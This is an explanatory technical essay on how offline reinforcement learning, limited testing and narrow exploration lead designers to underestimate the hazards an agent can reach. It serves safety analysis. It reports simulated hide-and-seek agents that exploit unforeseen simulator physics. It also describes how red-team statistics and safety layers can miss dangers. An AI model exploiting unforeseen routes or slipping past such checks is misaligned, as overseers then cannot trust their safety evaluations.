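The target is the usual one, the reward plus the value of the next state. The penalty lowers the values of actions chosen by the distribution μ, and α sets its strength. The Bellman term keeps the values of recorded actions close to the target, according to the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), but it does not do this for untried actions.

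To read Q as a probability, let the reward be 1 for entering D and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. If the Q-function is a table, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

Q(s, a) = target − α × μ(a | s) / f(a | s)

where f is the share of the recorded decisions at s in which the robot chose a. The version that Kumar and colleagues recommend also raises the values of recorded actions, which changes the last factor to μ/f − 1. At C, the correct value for advancing is 0.9. With α = 0.05 and μ split evenly between advancing and stopping, the two versions give these estimates:

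| Share of decisions at C in which the robot advanced | Basic penalty | Recommended penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 1 in 40 | −0.10 | −0.05 |

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. If the log contains a million decisions at C, the last row represents 25,000 attempts to advance, of which 90% succeeded, and the estimate is still below zero. Kumar and colleagues show that their guarantees hold with a smaller α when there are more data, so a designer can reduce this bias by lowering α, but the bias remains if α is unchanged. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, reports that practitioners often set α between 1 and 10. That may suit tasks with returns in the thousands, but on a scale from 0 to 1, the recommended penalty with α = 1 would give an estimate of −0.1 for an action that the robot chose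 a quarter of the time.

At B, the share f for advancing is 0, and the estimate can fall without limit. Anyone treating it as a probability would cut it off at 0. With the basic penalty, the value of B and the estimated chance of reaching D from A are then both 0.

The recommended penalty gives a slightly different result. It raises the values of recorded actions, and the robot always stopped at B in the log, so stopping there gets a value of 0.025 even though it never leads to D. If the robot advanced in half the recorded decisions at A, the estimated chance from A is 0.9 × 0.025, or about 0.02, all of which is error. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees only that the average value under the learned policy is too low. Individual values can still be too high, so a CQL value isn't a strict inner estimate of reachability. The proof also assumes that every action has some recorded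 data, so it doesn't cover B, where only stopping was recorded.

Kumar and colleagues measured the underestimate on the hopping robot. The table shows the predicted value minus the true value. BEAR is an earlier method that keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour.

| Dataset | CQL | CQL, basic penalty | Lowest of 20 Q-functions | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | −43.20 | −151.36 | +24,050 | +65.93 |
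| Mixed | −10.93 | −22.87 | +2,470 | +1,399.46 |
| Medium | −7.48 | −156.70 | +885,000 | +4.32 |

CQL was the only method whose predictions were too low on all three datasets, as intended. But these figures are for the policy that CQL had learned, which its penalty keeps close to the recorded behaviour. A reachability estimate is about the policy that is best at reaching the hazard, which may behave very differently.

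*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a formula for the underestimate when the learner makes no approximation errors. The underestimate grows with the chi-squared divergence between the policy being evaluated and the recorded behaviour. For a policy that always advances at C, this divergence is 1/f − 1, where f is the fraction of the time the robot advances there in the log. It is 1 if the robot advances half the time, 9 if one time in ten, and 39 if one time in 40. The estimate is therefore furthest below the true value for policies that rely on rarely recorded actions, which are the policies a hazard analysis most needs to consider.

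### Goals that need recorded actions

CQL's values represent the chance of reaching an outcome only if the reward is chosen specially. In *Actionable Models*, Chebotar, Hausman and colleagues (2021) trained robot arms with a Q-function that has this meaning from the start. They added a goal g as a third input and interpret Q(s, a, g) as the probability that the robot ends up at g.

Their training data came from more than 800,000 episodes that seven robot arms had recorded while learning other tasks. Any stretch of an episode is a successful example of reaching the state in which it ends. This supplies plenty of successes but no failures, so the network has no reason to give any action a low value. Chebotar and colleagues generate failures by assuming that an action with no recorded evidence of reaching g leads somewhere else. If ã is such an action, the probability of missing g is 1, so

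1 − Q(s, ã, g) = 1, and therefore Q(s, ã, g) = 0

For each recorded step, the training procedure samples another action, favouring those with high current estimates, and sets its target to 0. The full loss is

[Q(s, a, g) − y]² + [Q(s, ã, g) − 0]²

where y is 1 if the recorded step arrives at g, and otherwise is the discounted value of the next state.

With D as the goal, the log has no evidence that advancing from B gets the robot there, so the target for Q(B, advance, D) is 0, and A inherits a value of 0 too. The network might still output something higher if it generalises from similar steps, but training pushes that output down.

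Without the artificial failures, the same kind of Q-learning learned none of the four simulated tasks and had a success rate of 0% on the real robots.

Chebotar and colleagues partly correct this underestimate with goal chaining. They also train each stretch of an episode on goals from elsewhere in the dataset, using the current Q-value for that goal as the reward at the final step. If one episode shows how to pick up a cup and another shows how to put a cup on a plate, the value of getting the cup onto the plate can pass back through the second episode into the first. On real robots, the success rate for placing objects in containers was 66% with chaining and 8% without it. Both versions used the same robots and recordings, so anyone who judged the robots by the version without chaining would have greatly underestimated what they could do.

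*Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) notes that offline datasets often lack a complete demonstration from a given starting state to every goal, so an agent has to chain together pieces of different episodes. It can only chain pieces that were recorded, and the robot's log has no steps from B to C. If the log had included such steps in separate runs, chaining could have recovered the chance of 0.729, apart from discounting.

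### Predicting no visits at all

Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, apply the same caution to predictions about every future state at once. A zero-shot agent trains on recorded steps without knowing its task. It later receives a reward function and has to produce a suitable policy without further learning, so it needs to know in advance where its actions lead. The quantity that it learns is the successor measure,

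M(s, a, X) = sum over t ≥ 0 of γ^t × Pr(the state after step t + 1 is in X)

which is the discounted number of visits to the set X after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. A forward-backward representation approximates M with two learned vectors, one for the present state and action and one for the future state. Their dot product is large when the agent is likely to get from one to the other.

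In what Jeen and colleagues call the measure-conservative version, training adds a penalty of the same form as CQL's. Leaving out a term that keeps μ spread over several actions, it is

α × [average predicted visits after actions drawn from μ − average predicted visits after recorded actions]

where the averages run over future states and over tasks. As they explain it, if nobody knows where an action leads, the agent assumes a low probability that it leads to any future state.

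A robot that always advances from A enters D on its third step with probability 0.729. With γ = 0.95, the true measure is 0.95² × 0.729 = 0.658. If the penalty pushes the predicted visits after (B, advance) to 0, the estimate for A also becomes 0. The predictions then exclude C, and anything else in that direction, as destinations from B. These zeros can't be literally correct, because a robot that advances has to end up somewhere.

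Jeen and colleagues show the benefit of caution in a maze, using a related method that lowers estimates of value instead of estimates of visits. They removed every leftward action from the training data and asked the agents to reach two goals. The standard agent overestimated the value of the missing actions and reached neither goal, while the cautious agent reached both. But the object in the maze could still move left, and a reachability estimate based on the cautious agent's values would tend to leave out places it can reach only by moving left.

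On small datasets of 100,000 steps, the standard method had an average score of 99, compared with 136 for the measure-conservative version and 148 for the version that lowers values. On the full datasets, caution made much less difference: the standard method scored 256, and the cautious ones scored 271 and 267. The cautious methods are most useful when data are scarce, which is also when a log is likely to miss the most routes.

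### Good policies from wrong values

The methods in these papers are meant to find good policies from limited data, and none is presented as a way to map hazards. A policy can be good even if the value estimates it is based on are far too low. To choose between walking and taking the bus, an agent needs to know only which is better. If pessimism lowers both values by 40, or lowers the worse option's value more, the choice stays the same. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, notes that CQL's penalty may cause large deviations in the value estimates while still giving a policy with a performance guarantee.

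The same caution keeps the robot away from D, at least until somebody trains it further. But a low value for D is not evidence that the robot can't go there.

Recent work on offline learning still treats overestimation as the main danger, and too much pessimism mainly as a limit on performance. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on CQL and starts from the problem that untried actions can get erroneously high values. In *Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Chen (2025) warn that excessive conservatism can stop a policy from improving, and propose a milder method that adds a term for imitating the recorded behaviour. Their method may make the values more accurate, but better benchmark scores don't show that an estimate includes every reachable hazard.

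### When people read values as reachability

In goal-conditioned learning, where the agent receives a goal as an input, researchers use learned values to judge what is reachable. If the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it arrives, then, ignoring discounting, the value is minus the number of steps to the goal. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes learned values as negative temporal distances.

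*Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls its value function "the reachability estimator". The method converts the value into a cost, which is lower for goals that are easier to reach. When it uses several networks, it takes the lowest value, which gives the highest cost. If three networks estimate that a goal is 12, 15 and 40 steps away, the agent treats it as 40 steps away. This is sensible for choosing intermediate goals, because the agent avoids goals it may not be able to reach. But if a designer used the same function to list the hazards within 30 steps, one network's high estimate would exclude a hazard that the other two placed well within the limit.

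Discounting can make distant outcomes look unreachable even without pessimism or gaps in the data. Chebotar and colleagues equate the discounted value with the probability of reaching a goal, but the two are equal only when the discount factor γ is 1. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 on arrival, a goal that the agent is certain to reach after 500 more steps has a value of about 0.0066. A designer who reads that value as a probability and ignores outcomes below 1% would miss this goal.

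Small values are also hard to learn accurately. In the same example, a one-step detour lowers the value from about 0.00657 to 0.00650, so a tiny estimation error can hide the difference. Zhang (2026), in *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation*, analyses a simplified problem of this kind and shows that the difference in value between better and worse actions can become small relative to the error. To address this, Zhang adds rewards at intermediate states that seem to bring the agent closer to the goal. These rewards help the agent find its way, but the value is then no longer simply the probability of reaching the goal.

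Errors in goal values can also make the estimate too large. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that networks tend to give similar values to states that are close together in space, even if it takes a long time to get from one to the other. A goal on the far side of a long wall can then seem much quicker to reach than it is. Because the errors can go both ways, a learned goal value is neither an inner nor an outer estimate of what the agent can reach.

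### An agent that relies on the size of its values

Values that are too low directly affect the behaviour of the aspiration-based agents described earlier, because these agents aim for a total between the lowest and highest they estimate they can achieve. A two-month internship project under Jobst Heitzig tested whether agents could learn these limits instead of computing them from a known model.

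The intern adapted Q-learning and its neural-network version, DQN. The main algorithm learned three Q-functions together. One estimated the total the agent expected to achieve, and the other two estimated the limits of what would be possible afterwards. After each action, the algorithm aimed for the same relative position in the next state's range, as the apple-buying robot did.

The tests used a repeated bandit problem (a choice between options with uncertain payoffs, made over several rounds), a boat race, and an empty grid with an exit. The intern scaled the rewards so that a maximising policy would earn 1 in each environment. In the bandit problem, the algorithm underestimated what was feasible because its Q-values were too low. A change to the update rule corrected this, but the values were still small early in training, and the agent then tended to choose the maximising actions whatever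 its target was.

Suppose an agent can earn between 0 and 1 and its target is 0.5, but its highest estimate of what it can earn is 0.4. Because the target is above all its estimates, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate and may earn 1, twice the target. The underestimate causes the maximising behaviour that the target was meant to prevent.

The intern compared this rule with a simpler one that subtracts the reward actually received from the remaining target. Mixing the two worked well only when the simpler rule had most of the weight. The simpler rule depends less on accurate values, because the agent can detect that it has already collected too much and stop, if stopping is still possible in the environment.

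A later version trained separate Q-functions for the upper and lower limits. After 100,000 steps in the bandit problem and the boat race, the policies behind both limits had settled, but both Q-functions still underestimated the values. After a million steps, the original rule performed as well as the simpler one. An agent's behaviour can therefore settle long before its estimate of what it can achieve is accurate.

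These were preliminary experiments by an intern new to reinforcement learning, and ordinary DQN was unstable in the grid. The agents learned by trial and error, not from a fixed log, and nobody deliberately lowered their values. The results are therefore evidence about how low values affect such an agent, not about how often offline pessimism causes them. In the grid, the later version performed poorly even with separate Q-functions. The intern suspected, but did not test, that the two Q-functions had learned from different parts of the environment. The policy for the lower limit mostly stayed in the top-left corner, while the policy for the upper limit headed for the exit.

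## How does incomplete exploration leave reachable outcomes out?

Testers can underestimate the set of outcomes an agent can reach even when they can run new trials, within their budget, instead of relying on an old log. They may run too few trials, end them too early, or use a policy that never goes near the hazard. Running more of the same trials helps only with the first problem.

### Too few trials

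Suppose an outcome occurs with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. The probability that it never occurs in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 0.05 and solve:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. If p were above 3/n, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications. They give it for n above 30.

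After 10,000 clean trials, the bound is 3 in 10,000, so a million deployed episodes could contain about 300 occurrences. A less frequent hazard, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, has a 37% chance of never appearing in those trials but would occur about 100 times in a million episodes. To show that the probability of any occurrence over those million episodes is below the 1-in-10,000 cost-loss threshold from the earlier example, designers need about 30 billion clean trials.

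*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) states this limit as a theorem. For any fixed scoring rule and maximum number of trials, there is a harm rate below which observing no harm is not informative evidence of safety, no matter how varied the prompts are.

The rule also needs a count of independent trials, which published results don't always provide. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares figures from several AI developers and finds that one developer counts repeated runs of a single task, while another counts tasks and allows 30 attempts at each. Neither count can be used directly as n. A 0% rate reported without a denominator may also have been rounded down from a nonzero rate.

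### Searching for failures instead of waiting for them

Rare failures take a lot of testing to find, even in simulation. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues measured how much testing was needed for two kinds of trained agent in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). One drove a car in a racing simulator and failed if it hit a wall. The other kept a simulated humanoid standing and failed if it fell. Each episode began with a random track shape for the car or a random standing pose for the humanoid.

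Random testing runs the agent on randomly drawn starting conditions until it fails. The adversarial method first trains a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition. It then draws 1,000 track shapes or 10,000 poses, runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted probability, and repeats until the agent fails.

The network must be trained on examples of failures, but the finished humanoid agents hardly ever fell. Uesato and colleagues therefore used records from the agents' training, when they were weaker and fell more often. This works only if weak and finished agents fail in similar situations.

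The table gives the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure, as the median over five agents of each kind.

| Agent | Random testing | Adversarial search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

With a failure rate of 1 in 110,000, a test of 10,000 random episodes would show no falls 91% of the time. A tester would need about 330,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more than the agent's entire training took.

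Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler shortcut, rerunning the starting conditions that had led to failures during training. On the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure. For one of the five agents it found none, and they had to fall back on random testing. An agent can learn to handle the cases it failed on during training and still fail on others.

Another experiment compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent to find the most reliable one. By the end of random testing, 36 versions had never failed, so the results gave no way to choose between them. A separate measurement with 160,000 episodes per version found at least one failure in all but two of the 50, so at least 34 of the 36 do sometimes fall.

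Adversarial search is a large improvement over random testing, but it addresses only the shortage of trials. The search left each agent's policy unchanged and drew starting conditions from the same distribution as random testing, so random testing would eventually have found the same failures. Adversarial search can't show what an agent would do after further training.

### Trials that end too early

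If testers stop every trial after two steps, one short of D, the robot will never enter D in a million trials, and the rule of three will give an upper bound of 3 in a million on the probability of entry. That bound is correct for two steps, but a robot that keeps advancing for a third step reaches D with probability 0.729.

Long trials are expensive, and an AI agent may fail early in nearly all of them. Some testers therefore divide a long task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state just before each one, and give it a few attempts. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what testers can conclude if every attempt fails.

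The example has four milestones, with ten failed attempts at each. If the success rate p is the same at every milestone, solving (1 − p)^40 = 0.025 gives a 97.5% upper confidence bound of 8.8% for p. At that rate, the probability of passing all four in a row is about 6 in 100,000.

How reassuring this record is depends on what the agent loses when it fails. Suppose testers want to claim that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record supports this claim for up to 169 attempts, counting every try at a milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the record supports the claim for only 10 attempts. An agent that succeeds on 8.8% of attempts and keeps its progress will complete the task within 169 attempts more than 99.9% of the time.

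Even these numbers depend on two assumptions that the test doesn't check: there is no other route to the outcome, and the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than it was from the prepared state, whatever happened earlier.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show how the second assumption can fail even when the average success rates are right. Suppose a task has two milestones, and a hidden condition, such as a weak password, is present in one deployment out of ten. Every attempt at either milestone succeeds if the condition is present and fails if it is not. Tests from fresh starts would show a 10% success rate at each milestone, and multiplying those rates would give 1% for the whole task. The true figure is 10%, because an agent that passes one milestone is certain to pass the other.

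### Trials with the wrong policy

The rule of three bounds how often the tested policy reaches an outcome in the tested environment, but not how often another policy would reach it.

Suppose a hazard lies behind 30 choices, each with two options, and one wrong choice ends the episode. An agent that chooses at random gets there with probability (1/2)^30, or about once in a billion episodes. A million random episodes would come out clean 99.9% of the time, and the rule of three would then give a bound of 3 in a million. The bound is right for random play. A trained policy that has learned the 30 choices reaches the hazard every time. (If the testers cut every trial off after 29 choices, they would never see the trained policy reach it either.)

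How hard such a policy is to learn depends mostly on the feedback. If the agent is told only whether it reached the hazard, it relies almost entirely on luck and may need about a billion episodes. But if it can tell which choice ended the episode and takes the other option next time, it can make at most 30 mistakes, so it reaches the hazard by its 31st episode. A new task that happens to reward the intermediate steps could therefore make a once-in-a-billion event routine, without any change to the environment.

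### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes simulated agents, trained at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek, that learned strategies their designers had not foreseen. The arena had walls, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers, and agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place.

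Each episode lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 40% of them. After that, the hiders received a reward of 1 at each step if all of them were hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward, and neither team was rewarded directly for using boxes or ramps.

The agents began by running and chasing, then developed five more strategies. The table shows roughly how many training episodes passed before each one appeared, and what a tester who stopped just before then might have declared impossible. The last episode count comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

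| Strategy | Episodes | What would have looked impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Hiders build forts out of boxes | 25 million | Hiders shutting the seekers out |
| Seekers use ramps to jump in | 100 million | Seekers entering a closed fort |
| Hiders lock the ramps far away | 110 million | Hiders defending against ramps |
| Seekers "surf" on boxes | 380 million | Seekers entering a fort after the hiders have locked the ramps away |
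| Hiders lock all the boxes first | 458 million | Hiders defending against surfing |

These counts can vary for the same game. Elsewhere in the paper, Baker and colleagues report that their default model needed 132.3 million episodes to learn to lock the ramps away.

To surf, a seeker brings a box to one of the locked ramps, climbs the ramp, steps onto the box and grabs it. The simulator lets agents push themselves along even when they are not touching the ground, so the seeker can ride the box to the fort and jump in.

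Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. OpenAI's *emergent tool use* says that the researchers did not know the environment supported some of the strategies. A tester who stopped at 300 million episodes would have had seemingly good evidence that locking the ramps away kept the seekers out, because no new strategy had appeared for 190 million episodes. But surfing was reachable from the first episode, since it required only the ordinary movement and grabbing actions, and the agents hadn't learned it yet.

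In a variant of the game, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers, and the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, while the seekers still couldn't move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. A designer who guarded only against the expected strategy would have left this one unguarded.

Which strategies appeared also depended on the training set-up. In the most varied worlds, the agents went through all six stages. With one agent per team, no walls, and fixed boxes and starting positions, only two stages appeared. Batch size, the amount of experience used in each policy update, mattered too. Agents trained with batches of 64,000 learned to lock the ramps away, but those trained with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 never did. A trained agent may therefore miss a route because of its training settings, so its failure to find one doesn't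 prove that none exists.

This was a harmless game, and competition gave each team a constant reason to look for something new. An agent without opponents might never have learned to surf. We therefore can't infer from this experiment how often agents in general will find unexpected routes, but it does show that a very long period without new behaviour is weak evidence that none is left to find.

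### When exploration can cover everything

Testers can deliberately choose trials that cover the whole environment, rather than wait for agents to find new routes by chance. This works in small environments, and it can give a guarantee that holds for every policy.

The basic technique is optimism, the reverse of the pessimism used in offline learning. The exploration algorithm in *From Generative to Episodic* (2025) gives every action the highest possible value at the start and updates that value only when the agent tries the action. Untried actions retain this high value, so the agent keeps heading towards them. The algorithm aims to continue until every policy has only a small probability of reaching the states that remain under-explored.

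The robot with a gap in its records would try advancing from B as soon as it got there. If it always advanced, five runs would give it a more than 99% chance of entering D at least once. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the behaviour that produced an offline dataset fixes its coverage, whereas an agent that explores without a reward has to build coverage deliberately by running trials.

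Reward-free exploration aims to learn enough about the environment to compute a near-optimal policy for any reward specified later. A designer can then reward entry into a hazard, even one that nobody had thought of during exploration, and compute the highest probability with which any policy reaches it.

The cost grows quickly, however. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) cites algorithms that need a number of samples proportional, apart from logarithmic factors, to

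H³ × S² × A / ε²

where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and ε the error that the designer will tolerate. If we describe the state by yes/no features, each additional feature doubles S and so quadruples the cost. Ten more features multiply it by about a million. The tolerated error matters just as much. To distinguish a probability of 1 in 10,000 from zero, ε has to be about that small, and 1/ε² alone is then 100 million.

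### Exploring only the neighbourhood

In a large environment, an agent can try to explore only the states near its starting point. *Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs* (Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues, 2020) defines a state as L-controllable if some policy reaches it within L steps on average. Lim and Auer had already shown that finding every such state can take a number of steps exponential in L. This is difficult because the route to an L-controllable state may pass through states that are not L-controllable. *Layered State Discovery for Incremental Autonomous Exploration* (2023) notes that the agent may then have to explore the whole state space.

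Tarbouriech and colleagues therefore try to find only some of the reachable states. Their algorithm, DisCo, keeps a list of states the agent can already reach reliably and adds a new state only if the agent can get there through states on the list. The amount of exploration needed then grows much more slowly with L, although it is still proportional to L⁵, so doubling L multiplies it by 32.

Limiting the search this way can leave out outcomes that are very easy to reach. Suppose a faulty lift takes the robot to one of ten floors at random, and a hoist on every floor goes straight to the roof. The robot can reach the roof in two steps every time. Reaching one particular floor takes 19 steps on average (ten rides and nine returns). With L = 3, none of the ten floors qualifies for the list, so DisCo will not plan a route through them and stops without finding the roof. Tarbouriech and colleagues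 use a diagram with the same structure to show what their restriction excludes.

The individual floors are missing from the list too, although the robot lands on each in one ride out of ten. Leaving them out makes sense if the aim is to learn skills, because the robot can't choose to go to the seventh floor. But if there is a hazard on the seventh floor, a 10% chance of arriving there is too high to ignore.

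DisCo also requires a reset action that takes the agent back to the start from any state. A simulator can provide one, but a robot at the bottom of a stairwell can't get itself back to the top. An agent also has to reach a hazard to confirm by exploration that it is reachable. For serious hazards, this means exploring in a simulator, and the results cover only the routes the simulator reproduces.

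### Coverage with neural networks

Most agents of practical interest have too many states to count, so they rely on neural networks. According to *SUN* (2026), which proposes a new exploration method, exact methods for covering all reachable goals do not scale to deep reinforcement learning. Newer methods try to approximate this coverage but do not guarantee it.

*Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called ROVER to train agents before they have a task. ROVER adds an artificial state that represents all unexplored regions. MOReL's HALT state is similar, but MOReL penalises the agent for entering it, while ROVER uses its artificial state to balance visits to known states against expansion into new ones. In navigation tasks, including some with image inputs, ROVER covered the environment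 more evenly than standard methods. More even coverage makes missed outcomes less likely, but it does not guarantee that the agent explores everything it can reach.

Exploration also depends on what the designer counts as a new state. Baker and colleagues tested this in their hide-and-seek arena by rewarding agents for reaching states they had rarely visited. When the state included only the positions of the boxes on the floor, the agents moved around a lot and pushed the boxes to many places. When it also included the boxes' rotation and speed, or everything the agents could observe, they moved the boxes much less. There were so many slightly different states that the agents could find new ones without moving the boxes much.

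Baker and colleagues conclude that in complex environments, this kind of exploration needs people to hand-pick the features relevant to the behaviour they hope to find. This seriously limits its use for finding missed hazards, because designers who have overlooked a route may not know which features would lead an agent to it.

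## If the agent itself was trained to be cautious, why would it reach a missed outcome?

The pessimism that makes an estimate too small also steers the agent away from actions that the data don't cover. The robot with a gap in its records stops at B and never enters D, so an estimate that leaves out D is correct for this robot, and a guard at D would waste money.

This is a good objection, because cautious training methods are meant to prevent that. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes conservative Q-learning (CQL) as improving cautiously by keeping the policy near the data. By the textbook's account, behavioural cloning is safer still, but it only copies the recorded actions and so can't improve on them.

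The objection replaces the policy class Π in R(Π, H, δ) with the single trained policy π. D is outside R({π}, H, δ), and this rules out the hazard if four conditions hold: the designers deploy exactly this policy, the environment behaves as it did when they recorded the log, the agent never learns again, and no disturbance pushes it out of the states that the log covers. A controller with frozen parameters on a fenced-off factory floor might meet all four, but many projects plan from the start to violate at least one.

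### Learning again after offline training

Designers often train an agent offline first and then let it improve through new trials. Π must then include every policy that the further training might produce.

Low values can make the agent abandon its cautious behaviour at this stage. Suppose the robot gets a new task in which stopping at B earns 0.8 on average, but pessimistic training has given stopping a value of 0.2 and advancing a value of 0. Once the robot is free to experiment, it tries advancing and earns 0.4. When the value of advancing rises towards 0.4 and passes the 0.2 for stopping, the robot prefers advancing, even though it earns half as much and leads towards D. The robot will also correct the value of stopping if it keeps collecting data, but by then it may have entered D many times.

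In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) observed this effect with a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it elsewhere. The values that CQL learned offline were far below the true ones. When online training began, the values jumped and the arm's success rate dropped. The success rate recovered as the values rose to their true range. They call the drop "unlearning" and, as in the example above, explain that it happens because poor new actions look good next to values that are much too low.

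They compared several ways of continuing after offline training on 11 tasks, including mazes, a simulated kitchen and a robotic hand. The scores are averages out of 100.

| Offline method | Online method | Before online training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | CQL | 42 | 71 |
| CQL | Soft actor-critic, without pessimism | 42 | 29 |
| Cal-QL | Cal-QL | 44 | 90 |

Some tasks had large falls that the averages don't show. On a task in which the hand had to turn a pen, CQL fell from 55 to 13. The recorded data also mattered. In a maze where the data covered only one route, CQL's performance dropped at the start of online training and didn't recover. With varied data, CQL and Cal-QL did about equally well.

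Cal-QL, the method that Nakamoto and colleagues propose, changes one term of CQL's penalty. Where CQL pushes down Q(s, a), Cal-QL pushes down

max(Q(s, a), V^μ(s))

where V^μ(s) is the value of a reference policy, usually the recorded behaviour. Once Q(s, a) falls below V^μ(s), lowering it further no longer reduces the penalty, so the values stay on a realistic scale.

However, Cal-QL wouldn't put D back on the designers' list. If we count entering D as 1 and everything else as 0, the recorded behaviour at B has a value of 0, because the robot always stopped there. The floor is therefore also 0. Cal-QL corrects values that are lower than the records justify, but it can't add a step that is missing from the records.

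These experiments measured task success, not how often the agent entered dangerous states. They also kept the same task before and after the switch, which Nakamoto and colleagues list as a limitation. A new task gives the agent more reason to leave its old behaviour, so the results probably understate how far a policy can move from that behaviour.

Safety research treats the switch to online learning as the start of the risk. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an agent takes no unsafe actions during offline training because it takes no actions, but an agent that learns online under safety constraints may take many unsafe actions before it learns to satisfy them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that offline-to-online training is "not a loophole around safety". It recommends limiting the agent's allowed actions or adding a safety layer,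 and strictly monitoring the online stage.

*Failure-Aware RL* (2026) builds such a layer for robot arms. A learned model of the world predicts the safety cost of the next H steps under the task policy. The task policy acts unless the predicted cost is above a threshold ε, in which case a separate recovery policy takes over. This can keep the agent out of dangers that the model predicts, but the prediction is itself an estimate of what the agent can reach. A model trained only on the robot's log would have no record of the step from B to C. If it predicted that nothing happens after B, the recovery policy would never take over.

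### Joining recorded segments

An agent can also reach a missed outcome without trying anything new. Suppose the log contains 1,000 runs that start at A and go no further than B, and 1,000 that start at B and try to reach D through C. A designer who looks for runs from A to D finds none. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the probability of reaching D from A, which is correct for the recorded behaviour.

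A learner that uses the Bellman equation can combine data from the two groups to calculate the full chance of 0.729 from A, even without a complete run. If its task rewards something beyond C, it can join the two halves of the route and follow the whole route. Π has grown to include policies that switch between the logged policies at B.

Researchers call this stitching, and the goal chaining described earlier is one form of it. According to *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier offline methods such as CQL stitch implicitly through the Bellman equation. Pessimism offers little protection because every individual step is in the data. The designer mistook a list of episodes for a list of reachable outcomes. A value function trained with D as its goal might well have shown the danger.

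A standard kitchen benchmark provides a rough check that agents can do more than any recorded episode shows. A simulated robot arm must complete four sub-tasks in one episode. According to *Latent Plan Transformer for Trajectory Abstraction* (2024), the "mixed" version of the dataset contains no complete solution, so the agent has to piece one together. Nakamoto and colleagues found that Cal-QL scored 38 on this version after offline training and 80 after online training. A score of 80 means an average of 3.2 sub-tasks per episode. An agent that never completed all four could average at most 3, so the arm must have completed all four in at least about a fifth of its episodes. Because online training contributed to this result, it doesn't show how much the agent could have pieced together from the recordings alone.

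Whether an agent joins segments of different recorded episodes depends on how it learns. Decision Transformer, a method that predicts actions from recorded sequences and a desired return, is weak at this. *Latent Plan Transformer for Trajectory Abstraction* describes a maze dataset in which the recorded episodes had an average return of 3.98 and a best return of 47. Decision Transformer scored only slightly above the average. *QHyer* (2026) compares routes in another maze, using data from several policies. Decision Transformer wandered off and missed the goal, while implicit Q-learning, which learns values, moved smoothly from one policy's segments to another's and reached it. If a team tested the first kind of agent and later trained the second kind on the same data, it would change which outcomes its agent can reach, even if the environment stayed the same.

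### Disturbances and accumulated error

The estimate can also fail for a policy that never changes, if the environment does. Suppose a trolley starts bumping the robot from B to C in one out of 100 visits to B. This changes the transition probabilities, but Π still contains the same single policy. Staying close to the data doesn't protect the robot at C, because the log contains runs that began there and went on to D. If the cautious policy copies those runs, the robot enters D with probability 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.0081 per run. With the costs used earlier, the threshold for installing a guard is 0.0001, so the guard is worthwhile even though the robot never chooses to leave B.

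Small errors have a similar effect over long runs. If each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking the agent outside its data, the chance of this happening at least once is about 1% in 10 steps and 63% in 1,000 steps, which corresponds to a larger H in the definition. A designer who checked only short episodes would have had little warning.

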